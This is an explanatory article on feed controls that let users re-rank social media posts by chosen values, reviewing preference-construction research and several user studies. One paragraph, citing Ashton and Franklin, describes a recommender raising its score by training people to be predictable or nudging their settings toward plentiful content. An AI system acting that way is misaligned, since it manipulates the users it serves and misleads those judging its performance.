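# Whether using feed controls changes what people want from their feeds

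## How a feed control turns a wish into a ranking

A social media feed is the ordered stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. On most large platforms, a recommender system, which is software that predicts what each user will respond to, sets the order, and users influence it mainly through what they click, watch and like. Researchers and a few smaller services have built tools that let users say which values, topics or qualities the feed should favour, then re-order the posts within seconds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes one such tool, MySky, which runs on the network Bluesky and has sliders for "Engaging", "Constructive" and "Politics".

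Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that what people want from a feed can be ambiguous, because it depends on competing goals they have not yet worked out, and that it can change as those goals do. Designers of feed controls have tended to assume instead that people already know what to ask for. If Barua, Wang and Zhang are right, a person's final settings may differ a good deal from what they originally wanted, and it is not obvious what that difference means. Interpreting it requires knowing how a control turns a wish into a ranking of posts.

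### Ranking by predicted engagement

Engagement ranking orders a feed by predicted clicks, likes, watch time and similar behaviour. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a Knight First Amendment Institute guide for general readers, defines engagement as any score based only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. It explains that platforms rely on engagement because clicks and likes give feedback on every post. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether its users will still be there next year, but nobody can trace those outcomes back to the decision to show one post at one moment.

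X, formerly Twitter, has a ranking system that is unusually easy to examine because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a post through the 2025 version. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in 15 ways, such as liking, replying or reposting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and adjusts the total. For example, the default settings cut a post's score by a quarter if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it. Filters also remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

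In documentation updated in May 2026, X (2026) gives the central formula as

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action)),

where P(action) is the predicted probability of an action and Σ means the sum over all the actions. Likes and reposts carry positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, so a post that seems likely to annoy the viewer sinks. The 2025 code left out the working values of the weights, and X added them only on 13 August 2026. A copied link, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, counts 40 times as much as a like. At that rate a 1% chance that the viewer will copy the link adds as much to a post's score as a 40% chance of a like.

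Weights of this kind make up the feed objective, the quantity a ranking system is built to maximise. Small differences in the objective can have large effects. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site; it then switched to expected watch time.

### Ranking by chosen values

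A value-based control keeps the weighted sum but replaces the predicted actions in it with qualities of the post, and it lets the user set the weights.

The platform first selects a batch of posts in its usual way. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then reads each post and scores how strongly it expresses each value on a list. On the scale that Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, use, 0 means that the value is absent, 1 that the post expresses it weakly and 2 that it does so strongly. The user attaches a value weight to each value, usually a number from -1 to 1. A positive weight asks for more of the value, a negative weight for less, and a zero leaves it out of account. The program multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest:

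s = r · w = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + …

Here r is the list of a post's scores, w is the list of the user's weights, and s is the total that determines the post's place. This last step is called re-ranking because it re-orders posts the platform has already chosen.

Take three posts and two values, wisdom and cheerfulness. Post A is wise but not at all cheerful, post B is the reverse, and post C has a little of each. The table shows each post's total for two users, or for one user on two occasions.

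| Post | Wisdom | Cheerfulness | Total with weights (1, 0.4) | Total with weights (0.3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With the first weights, for example, post C scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, and the feed order is A, C, B. The second weights reverse the order to B, C, A.

The distance a slider moves is a poor guide to how much the feed changes. Halving both weights changes nothing, since every total halves and the order stays the same. Moving one slider a long way may also change nothing. If the user leaves wisdom at 1 and raises cheerfulness from 0.4 to 0.9, the totals become 2 for A, 1.9 for C and 1.8 for B, which is the same order as before. The order flips only when cheerfulness overtakes wisdom, and near that point a small movement is enough.

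No setting can put post C alone at the top, because its total always falls exactly halfway between those of A and B. Someone who wants posts that are both wise and cheerful, but has little use for either quality by itself, cannot express that preference with these two sliders. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, accept that such weights miss preferences for particular combinations, but defend them as an interpretable starting point that industry already uses widely.

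Their own version scores posts from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values. In one of their examples, tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security has a weight of 0.25, so a post about security needs four times the score to rank equally with a post about tradition. Another example has two imagined users with opposite tastes. Jeanne gives caring a weight of 1 and Jeff gives it -1, so a post with the full score of 6 for caring gets 6 in Jeanne's feed and -6 in Jeff's.

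The ranking is also limited by the posts the formula is given. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-rank only what X's own For You feed returns, so every post has already passed through an engagement filter, and tied posts keep the platform's order. A user who asks for wisdom can bring forward only the wise posts already in the batch. If there are hardly any, the result will look much as though the control had no effect, and the user may well move the slider again.

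### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

The two kinds of ranking use different evidence about what people want. A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour, on the presumption that someone who picks one option over another prefers it. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, or sets in a control. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out weaknesses in both. Behaviour depends on the options available, while answers depend on the wording of the question and may also be inaccurate.

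A reflective preference is what a person wants from their feed after considering their goals and values. Barua and colleagues distinguish it from a stated preference because it emerges as people think and cannot be produced on demand.

For example, a man scrolling in bed stops most nights at clips of strangers arguing about politics, watches to the end and sometimes replies. His revealed preference is for political quarrels. One evening, irritated, he opens the settings and drags the politics slider down to -1, which is a stated preference. Later he thinks about what he uses the feed for. He votes in local elections and likes to know what the council is doing, but he also wants to be asleep by eleven. On reflection, he wants local political reporting, far fewer quarrels, and no politics late at night. The slider recorded none of these distinctions, and a setting of -1 would bury the council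 news along with the quarrels.

A setting in a control is thus always a stated preference, but it is a reflective one only if some thought went into it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) defines a related idea, the "considered preference", as the choice a person would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Unlike a reflective preference, which is defined by the process of thinking, a considered preference is defined by the conditions of the choice, and it is harder to observe because those conditions seldom hold.

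Commercial recommenders have mostly relied on behaviour rather than stated preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers have widely dropped stated preferences such as ratings because they predict what users will do less well. This comparison shows less than it appears to, because behaviour is also the measure of success. The man in bed moved his slider because he disliked what he had been doing, and a preference stated for that reason will tend to predict the next night's viewing poorly.

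### What can lie behind a moved slider

A woman might start with the weights (1, 0.4) from the table, which put wisdom well ahead of cheerfulness, then read through the list of values, look at the re-ordered posts, make some adjustments and stop at (0.3, 1). The order of her feed would now be reversed. At least four things could explain the change in weights.

Her change of setting may be preference discovery, which means finding out that one already wanted something but had not noticed it or put it into words. Perhaps she has long opened the app to be cheered up but never thought of that as something she could ask for. If so, her second setting better describes what she wanted even when she chose the first.

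Preference construction means forming a preference while being asked about it or while choosing. On this account, she had no preference between wisdom and cheerfulness until a panel showed her the two words. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a rating reflects the perspective a person happens to take, rather than one true degree of liking. That perspective can vary with the question, the person's mood, the reference points on offer and the time since they saw the item. If the panel had said "humour" instead of "cheerfulness", she might have formed a different preference and been just as sincere.

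Preference change, unlike preference construction, replaces a preference someone already held with a different one. She did want wisdom, and now she wants it less. The cause may be the feed itself or something unrelated, such as a hard month at work. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which preferences and behaviour shape each other, so a system that steers what people consume can, over time, alter what they want.

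The last possible explanation is measurement noise, meaning that her number changed even though what she wanted did not. Few people have an exact figure for cheerfulness in mind, and the same person might choose 0.4 one day and 0.6 the next. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) accordingly treats the link between a person's answers and their underlying preferences as partly random. Noise easily explains a small shift but is a less plausible explanation for a complete reversal like hers, though a careless first setting could account for it.

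In real cases, several of the four can contribute to a single adjustment, and some adjustments fit none of them well. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* notes that preferences also depend on context, such as location, company and mood. A person who wants wisdom at breakfast and cheerfulness at midnight has one stable preference but needs two settings to express it. Or the woman may value wisdom as much as ever but turn the slider down because she has learned that it brings up motivational slogans, which the language model gives top scores for wisdom.

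### What an optimiser should do with the answer

The designer of a system that maximises fit with users' settings should treat her two answers differently depending on why they differ. If she made a discovery, the system should discard the first setting and use the second. If both settings are noisy readings of one fixed want, the usual remedy is to average them. That gives weights of (0.65, 0.7) and totals of 1.3 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.35 for C, close to a three-way tie. Averaging is a reasonable guard against noise, but after a discovery it would give her a feed that hardly distinguishes between the posts, which she didn't ask for either time.

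If a panel's options help construct a user's preference, there may be no figure independent of those options for the system to estimate. Asking her again with the same panel could well produce the same answer, which would look reassuring even though whoever wrote the panel had supplied part of it. If her preference changes over time, her latest setting is correct for now but will go out of date, so the system has to keep asking. It also matters who or what caused the change.

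Ashton and Franklin argue that when an algorithm learns from users repeatedly, a better score has three possible explanations that are hard to tell apart: the algorithm may have learned people's tastes more accurately, those tastes may have changed, or the algorithm may have trained people to act in ways that suit its objective. A recommender can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. Ashton and Franklin mainly discuss engagement, but the problem remains when sliders replace clicks. If a company rewards a system for matching feeds to settings, the system could improve its score by finding more suitable posts, or by shifting people's settings towards the sort of post that is already plentiful. Ashton and Franklin think forbidding all influence would go too far, because people sometimes welcome a change in their own tastes, even when a recommender caused it.

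## What people can say before they use a control

A designer could average a user's settings, keep the latest one or keep asking. The right choice depends on what the user had in mind before using the control, and users can often put very little of that into words. The articulation gap is the difference between what people would want from a feed and what they can say unaided. A wide gap could mean that users have preferences but lack the words for them, or that they have not formed preferences yet. Psychologists and consumer researchers debated these possibilities long before social media existed, mostly using gambles and shopping as examples.

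### Preferences formed in answer to a question

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) starts from the fact that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. People have more basic values and must work out specific preferences from them when a situation requires it. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, had already made this case in 1991. For example, someone may want to be well informed and also want calm evenings. Those values don't specify how much political news the person would give up for more calm, so the person has to decide on the spot when setting a politics slider.

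*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that, because their mental capacity is limited, consumers often come to a choice without well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task. If the strategy depends on the task, two ways of asking that ought to be equivalent may produce different answers. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews many experiments in which this happened.

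Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran a well-known experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. Each pair had a "P bet", which gave a high probability of a modest win, and a "$ bet", which gave a low probability of a large one.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Gain after a win | Cost of a loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
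| P bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | 9 chips gained |
| $ bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | 9 chips gained |

On average, the two bets are worth the same. The gamblers first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put a higher price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Even when they had chosen the P bet, they still put a higher price on the $ bet 87% of the time.

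This kind of inconsistency can cost money. Suppose a gambler would rather play the P bet, but values it at 7 chips and the $ bet at 10. An experimenter sells him the $ bet for 10 chips, lets him swap it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 7. The gambler has lost 3 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

Slovic attributes the reversals to people using different shortcuts for the two tasks. When naming a price, they start from the amount they could win, 79 chips, and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. When choosing, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 41% with cash prizes to 24% with prizes such as a cinema pass or a restaurant dinner. This fits the explanation, because those prizes aren't expressed in dollars, as the price is.

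Another experiment that Slovic describes is closer to using a feed control. Given two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People choosing between options can go by whatever matters most to them, but to make two options equal they must decide how much of one thing is worth how much of another. Setting wisdom at 1 and cheerfulness at 0.4 requires the same kind of decision. A user could sincerely say that wisdom matters more, then set weights that favour cheerfulness, without any change in what they want.

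Economists disliked the casino result and tried hard to get rid of it. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals still occurred. Later teams eliminated the reversals in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A feed that re-orders itself after every adjustment also offers repetition and feedback, but it doesn't penalize people for setting its sliders inconsistently.

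Slovic claims that people make up some of their preferences as they go. He has in mind choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes or surgery, where people have no "master list" to consult. A person's feed may matter less than surgery, but controlling it is also an unfamiliar task. Few people have ever had to weigh 19 values against one another, as the system of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues lets them do.

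### A model of the user who is not an expert

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) think it is unrealistic to assume, as designers of AI shopping assistants usually do, that users are experts who can answer any question about what they want. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which ground a boot can handle, and so couldn't answer a question about it. *Beyond expert users* proposes a model called COPREF ("co-constructed preferences"), in which users learn what to ask for during the conversation.

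In the model, items such as boots have a set of features, F, and the user has a target item, x\*. What the user wants on any feature f is whatever value the target has on it, written φ_f(x\*). If the target is a wide boot, the user wants a wide boot, but may not know it. The preference state S_t is the subset of features on which the user has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. For an expert user, S_t equals F from the start. For a COPREF user it begins small and can only grow:

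S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ … ⊆ S_{T+1} ⊆ F,

where T is the number of turns. At the end, the user judges the recommended items only by the features in the final state. An agent can therefore find the ideal boots and still fail, because a customer who never learned that width matters may pick the pair next to them.

How a feature enters the preference state depends on its type. Saracay and colleagues take the three types from information economics.

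| Type of feature | What the user needs first | Example | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | Size | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | A look at real options | A detachable hood | An example |
| Credence | Background knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

The agent's message must also mention the feature. Showing a coat adds no information about hoods if the description doesn't mention the hood. The types can also differ between people. For example, a tailor doesn't need an explanation of lyocell.

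Saracay and colleagues apply the model to clothes, films and books, but it also fits feeds fairly well. "Less politics" would be a search feature for most people. Whether someone enjoys a sarcastic tone may be an experience feature, and the reliability of unfamiliar news sources seems to be a credence feature. A panel with only labelled sliders is in effect a list of questions, so it could elicit preferences only about search features. A re-ordered feed adds examples, and a definition beside each slider adds a short explanation.

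### Twenty-five people shop for a sweater

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. The participants filled out an online form covering ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, they could write down a preference, ask for examples, ask for an explanation, or answer "I don't care". Anyone who asked for help received it and was then asked the question again.

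All 25 people asked for help with at least one of the ten features. Of these people, 56% asked only for examples or only for explanations, and 44% asked for both. People wrote down a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for explanations. Every feature except gender was of different types for different people. Requests for explanations were concentrated on a few features, mainly shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie.

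Strikingly, people asked for help even with something as familiar as a sweater, but asking for examples took one click and doesn't prove that they couldn't have answered without them. The unlocking rates are weaker evidence. When participants saw the question again, they could only write a preference or answer "I don't care", so those who were still unsure couldn't say so. No group answered the same question twice without help in between, so we don't know how much thinking again achieves by itself. The researchers also recruited a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth.

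The scoring is inconsistent because it counted "I don't care" as a settled preference the first time and as a failure to form one the second time. Some of the people whom the examples supposedly failed to help may have looked at the pictures and found that they didn't mind.

### Agents that ask and do not explain

The same researchers built a benchmark, COSHOP, to measure how well AI agents serve such users. It has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: H&M clothing, MovieLens films and Goodreads books. Each user's target is an item a real customer recently bought or rated highly. An agent gets up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the simulated user, who knows only the features in the final preference state, picks the target.

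The highest score by any of the five models tested was 56%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the clothing catalogue. The best result on books was 20%. The models had more difficulty learning users' preferences than searching. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the user's full preferences at the start, and 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question was enough to elicit the user's preference about any feature, but 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

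The transcripts suggest why. No agent volunteered explanations of technical features, so none unlocked any credence features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm things they had already made clear. Agents showed examples but tended to describe only the features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced those descriptions with complete ones, the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 36% to 46%.

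AI companies have since released stronger models, so 56% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The benchmark is also circular, because its simulated users follow the rules of COPREF, under which an agent that never explains must miss every credence feature. Those rules fit real people only loosely. Saracay and colleagues sorted features by how often customers had bought items with them, which made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers of books. Most actual readers can name an author they like without help. The results do support the conclusion that, if users resemble the model, asking them more questions is a poor substitute for showing and explaining.

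### Stated interests and behaviour in news

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a mobile news app whose users list their interests in a profile. Park could compare profiles with clicks for 698 people, and 77.22% of them had listed the category they clicked most. This is limited evidence that people know their own interests, because the match was still 61.54% when Park randomly shuffled the lists among users. A single category drew 69% of all clicks, so any list that included it was likely to match any user's clicks.

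A stricter measure compares each user's stated interests with the three categories they clicked most. It divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on either list. A user who lists politics, business and science but mostly clicks on politics, crime and health has one category in common out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The mean was 0.2283, against 0.161 for the shuffled lists. The mean is low partly because listing many interests limits the score. Someone who lists eight interests, including all three of their most-clicked categories, scores only 3/8, or 0.375. It is also low partly because some users have few clicks, and it rises to 0.310 among the 175 users with at least ten.

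Stated interests evidently help predict what people will read, though not a great deal. The articulation gap may not explain all the rest. Headline sections accounted for 65.4% of the clicks, and a person can open a prominent story about a murder without any standing interest in crime. Park also had only one undated copy of each profile, so some users may have edited their interests after the clicks. And an accurate profile can still get a low score, as the man who watches political quarrels in bed would if he sincerely asked for council news.

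In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who use social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them any more than with low-quality ones.

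Kim and colleagues interviewed only people with a gap between the two measures, meaning that they had engaged with low-quality news but given that kind of content one coin or none. This criterion is easy to meet, because an even split would put only 1.25 coins on each post. We cannot tell from the 20 interviews they analysed how common the gap is, because they excluded people without one.

In the interviews, each participant picked one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a young conservative) and designed an ideal feed for that person. They named the values that should guide the feed, then ranked posts from a set of 15. They then compared their feed with one that ordered the posts by the engagement each had originally received. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did, and had more trustworthy sources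 near the top. Most participants also found their own feeds more satisfying.

When people design a feed for somebody else, they may choose what they think a good citizen should read, which is not quite what they want for themselves. Kim and colleagues used fictional users to reduce the pressure on participants to look respectable, and they acknowledge that this took participants further from their own feeds.

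Participants had little trouble naming values such as balance and accuracy, but found it harder to decide between them. One hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but also likely to stir up hostility between the parties, and noticed the conflict only on seeing the post. This is much what Fischhoff and colleagues would predict, since participants had basic values but had not worked out how to trade them off. A ranking formula needs those trade-offs, in the form of weights, before it can order any posts.

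### Wanting something one cannot describe

A person who cannot describe a preference may still have one. Someone might be unable to explain which tone he likes in a post, yet pick out the posts that have it every time. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson makes a related objection to the theory of construction. He accepts that construction often plays an important part, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, and their habit of relying on whatever comparison is at hand. A shopper cannot tell from the label whether a "medium" pillow will suit her, so she may compare it with the soft and firm ones beside it on the shelf. She may still sleep better on one of the three, and would find out which if she tried them.

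The commentary *The Synthesis of Preference* likens Simonson's "inherent preferences" to the master list that Slovic rejected. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, calls the idea of an inherent preference unclear and argues that preferences can be constructed and still be stable. A person who works out the same answer from the same values every time will look as consistent as one who remembers it.

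COPREF fits Simonson's side of this argument, although Saracay and colleagues describe preferences as constructed and cite both Fischhoff and Bettman. The target x\* is fixed before the conversation begins, and so is φ_f(x\*), the value the user wants on each feature f. An agent can influence which features she becomes aware of, but it can't change those values. In the terms used for moved sliders, this is preference discovery. The casino gamblers do not fit the model, because no fixed target could rank the P bet both above and below the $ bet.

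Even so, a COPREF user can appear to change her mind. When she knows only about price, she picks the cheaper, narrow boots. Once she learns that boots differ in width, she prefers the wide pair. Her target hasn't changed, but an observer who saw only the two choices might well conclude that her taste had. Someone whose weights for wisdom and cheerfulness swap places after she reads through a list of values could also have kept the same target.

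The model assumes that people never revise preferences they have settled, though Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may. This assumption is harder to justify for feeds than for boots. A boot that is too narrow will hurt whatever the buyer believed in the shop, but a user gets no comparable sign that 0.4 is the wrong weight for cheerfulness.

The sweater study also does not show which process was at work. A participant who asked for a V-neck after looking at pictures of necklines may have recognised an existing preference, or may have been drawn to the best photograph. Showing different participants different sets of pictures would have helped to separate these possibilities. If the answers had stayed much the same, recognition would be the more likely explanation.

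People can also name a quality they want without being able to recognize it in a feed. Two of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted to build feeds that were "educational" and "trustworthy", but did not know which outlets were reliable. They ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Reliability was a credence feature for them, meaning that they could not have judged it by looking at more posts. A user in their position could set a trustworthiness slider to 1, study the re-ordered feed, and still not know whether the system had done what she asked.

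## Choosing from a library of values

People who struggle to say what they want from a feed may do better with a list to choose from. A list gives them the words, and it may include qualities they would never have thought to ask for. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and that decision can affect what people choose. Alexandria, a browser extension for X, has an unusually long list of 78 values, each with its own slider. Kolluri and colleagues built it, interviewed 12 people as they used it, and ran an experiment with 257 people.

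### From 145 values to 78

The researchers began with 145 values from six published frameworks. Three describe people and cultures in general: Milton Rokeach's survey of values, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The others describe what people value in recommender systems, in Reddit communities, and in exchanges with tourism organisations on the Chinese network Weibo. Because the sources vary so much, the library has sliders as different as "Salvation" and "Asking for a better deal".

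Two researchers removed the values that a language model couldn't judge from a single post, such as "Control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "Diversity of Content", which describes a whole feed. They also removed values that depend heavily on the individual reader, such as "Personal Preferences". This left 111 values. They cut platform-specific wording from the definitions, then gave the definitions to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, for scoring posts. In a check on 12 values, the model agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a post expressed a value at all. Agreement was lowest for "Restraint", at 68.8%.

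To find near-duplicates, the researchers collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds and measured how often pairs of values appeared in the same posts. When two values had a correlation of 0.6 or higher, they kept the one that came first in their list and dropped the other, which left 78 values. For example, they dropped "Happiness" because it was strongly correlated with "Cheerful".

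Two values can appear in the same posts and still mean different things to the person choosing between them. Alexandria's users see "Cheerful" rather than "Happiness" because of little more than the order of a list, but the wording matters if people form preferences partly in response to the words they see.

### Starting with five values

Alexandria first shows new users five of its 78 values: "A World at Peace", "Education and Entertainment", "Knowledge, Informativeness", "Appreciation" and "Collectivism". Users can raise, lower or ignore each one. To choose these five, Kolluri and colleagues converted every value's name and definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then sorted the values into five clusters and took the value nearest the centre of each.

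The program uses the first answers to recommend more values. It calculates

p = (d₁e₁ + d₂e₂ + … + dₖeₖ) / k,

where k is the number of values the user has set, e is the embedding of each one, and d is 1 if the user raised it or -1 if they lowered it. It then shows the ten remaining values whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as p. Someone who raises "Knowledge, Informativeness" will therefore tend to see other values related to knowledge. Lowering a value makes similar ones less likely to appear, even though a person who dislikes one of them may well want to lower the others too.

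After these steps, the user can open the full list, which defines each value, and set strengths from 0.1 to 1 in either direction. The extension scrolls through the user's For You feed in the background, collects about 70 posts, and re-orders them by the weighted sum of their scores. This takes five to ten seconds and happens again whenever the user changes a setting or scrolls down for more posts. Users go back and forth between the list and the re-ordered feed so quickly that it is hard to tell which one prompted an adjustment.

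### What twelve people noticed

The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Participants first talked about their usual feeds, then installed the extension and chose values from one of the six frameworks, not knowing that a larger library existed. They re-ranked their feeds and adjusted their choices, then repeated the exercise with all 78 values and compared the two menus.

Many participants had no specific values in mind for their feeds beforehand. After exploring the options and seeing the re-ranked posts, some became more aware of what they wanted to see or avoid. One woman, P8, noticed a value on the list and said, "It says obedient, and I'm thinking of those trad wife videos". These videos celebrate life as a traditional housewife, and she decided they were not for her. The final library has no value called "obedient", so she probably saw it in the smaller menu.

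This looks like preference discovery. P8 already knew the videos, and the menu gave her a word she could use to avoid them. But her remark would sound the same if the menu had helped to form the preference. She may not have minded the videos much until she saw them next to a word she disliked.

Another participant, P12, saw a lot of political posts after she first set her values in the full library. She asked, "What values did I select that might be causing that?", and wondered which ones to lower. After further changes she noticed a big difference. She learned what the sliders did, but perhaps nothing about her own wishes, because she apparently hadn't wanted the political posts in the first place.

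It is unclear how common such experiences are. Kolluri and colleagues interviewed only 12 people, once each, and attribute results to "many" or "some" of them without giving numbers. Before the participants installed the extension, the interviewers asked what they liked and disliked about their feeds and how they tried to control them. They did not ask which values participants wanted, so the later answers cannot be compared with an earlier one.

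Ten of the 12 preferred the full library. Several said it let them be more precise, and one found some of its additional values more concrete. However, everyone used the small menu first. By the time they reached the library, they had practised with the tool, and the interviewer had just asked them what was missing.

### What people set in the experiment

Kolluri and colleagues randomly gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the six frameworks, which list between 6 and 32 values each. After the first re-ranking, participants had ten minutes to change their settings and look at the feed. They re-ranked it 6.8 times on average, with little difference between people who had the full library (6.5) and people who had a single framework (6.9). This count doesn't show whether they were refining their preferences or testing what the buttons did.

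Participants with the full library set 48.9% of the values on average, or about 38 sliders each. Even the least used value, "Committing", which covers promises to act on a post, was set by 31.8% of them, though that is only 14 of 44 people. The researchers conclude that preferences are diverse enough to need a large library. But the figure for "Committing" would be similar if about a third of the participants had set every value on the list, as people paid to test a tool might. The number of values people set did vary widely.

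The starting menu also seems to have influenced which values people used. All five of its values were among the eight that participants set most often, and the top three all came from it. For example, 77.3% of participants set "Collectivism", but only 45.5% set "Individualism", the opposite end of the same dimension in Hofstede's framework. This gap is probably because Alexandria shows everyone "Collectivism" on its first page, rather than because X users have so many more opinions about it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting values may affect which values people explore, at least in a short experiment.

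### Why Equality fell from 0.50 to 0.07

The average weight for "Equality" was 0.50 among people who found it in a single framework and 0.07 among people with the full library. Average weights differed significantly between the two conditions for 18 values, and for 17 of them the average was closer to zero in the full library. Kolluri and colleagues call this value displacement. The table shows six of the 18, with the share of full-library participants who raised or lowered each one.

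| Value | Average weight, single framework | Average weight, full library | Raised it in full library | Lowered it in full library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.07 | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| A World at Peace | 0.62 | -0.02 | 38.6% | 40.9% |
| Collectivism | 0.40 | -0.10 | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| Quality of Content | 0.68 | 0.36 | 40.9% | 4.5% |
| Adding humor | 0.72 | 0.45 | 50.0% | 4.5% |
| Adherence to Norms | 0.06 | -0.30 | 11.4% | 40.9% |

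These averages come from different people, so the experiment does not show that any individual changed their mind about equality. The researchers also tested each value separately without correcting for the number of tests. With 78 tests, about four differences of this size would probably appear by chance. This makes the result for any single value less reliable, but chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern.

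Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the larger menu let people be more precise. Someone with a short list might raise "Equality" because it is the closest available option, while someone with the full library could choose "Broadminded", "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead. Comments from people who had only one framework offer some support for this. Of the 84 comments that named a missing value, 55 described something the full library contained. One person wanted "progressive values, human rights values, art and literature values".

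The explanation works reasonably well for "Quality of Content". Hardly anyone lowered it in the full library, and more than half left it alone, as they might if they had found something that suited them better. It works less well for "Equality". Two-thirds of full-library participants set that slider, and nearly half of those participants turned it down. Finding a more exact word for equality would explain leaving the slider at zero, but not asking for less equality. The average is close to zero mainly because people disagreed. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warned in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that average weights across a large group do not describe how individuals behave.

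"A World at Peace" and "Collectivism" are even harder to explain by precision, because they were among the three most used values in the library. Both were also on the starting page, which only full-library participants saw, so the two groups differed in how they first saw these values as well as in how many others they could choose from. Some people may have lowered "A World at Peace" because they expected it to bring up posts about war. Others may have felt they ought to press one of the three buttons beside each value.

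Participants also seem to have made little use of the sliders' finer settings. If everyone had left the sliders at full strength, the average weight of each value would equal the share of participants who raised it minus the share who lowered it. The two figures nearly match for "Equality" (0.07 and 6.9%) and "Adherence to Norms" (-0.30 and -29.5%), and they are about as close for the other values in the table. The full library may have helped people choose more exactly which values to set, but they seem to have treated most of them as a choice between more, less and no opinion.

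"Adherence to Norms" is the one value that moved away from zero. People who had only the Reddit framework gave it an average weight of 0.06, while people with the full library mostly turned it down. They may have read the phrase differently depending on the values listed with it. The Reddit list also includes spam, abusive content and trust, so following the norms might suggest a well-run forum. In a library that also offers "Freedom", "Broadminded" and "Self-expression, authenticity", the same words could suggest conformity. If so, neither weight is simply a more precise measure of the same preference.

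### Spreading weight over more options

People may also give each value less weight because they are dividing it among more values. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed research on this in decision analysis, where people weigh objectives such as cost and environmental damage before choosing a plan. The weights usually have to add up to one, so they get smaller as the list gets longer. With n objectives, the average weight that a large group gives to any one of them tends towards 1/n.

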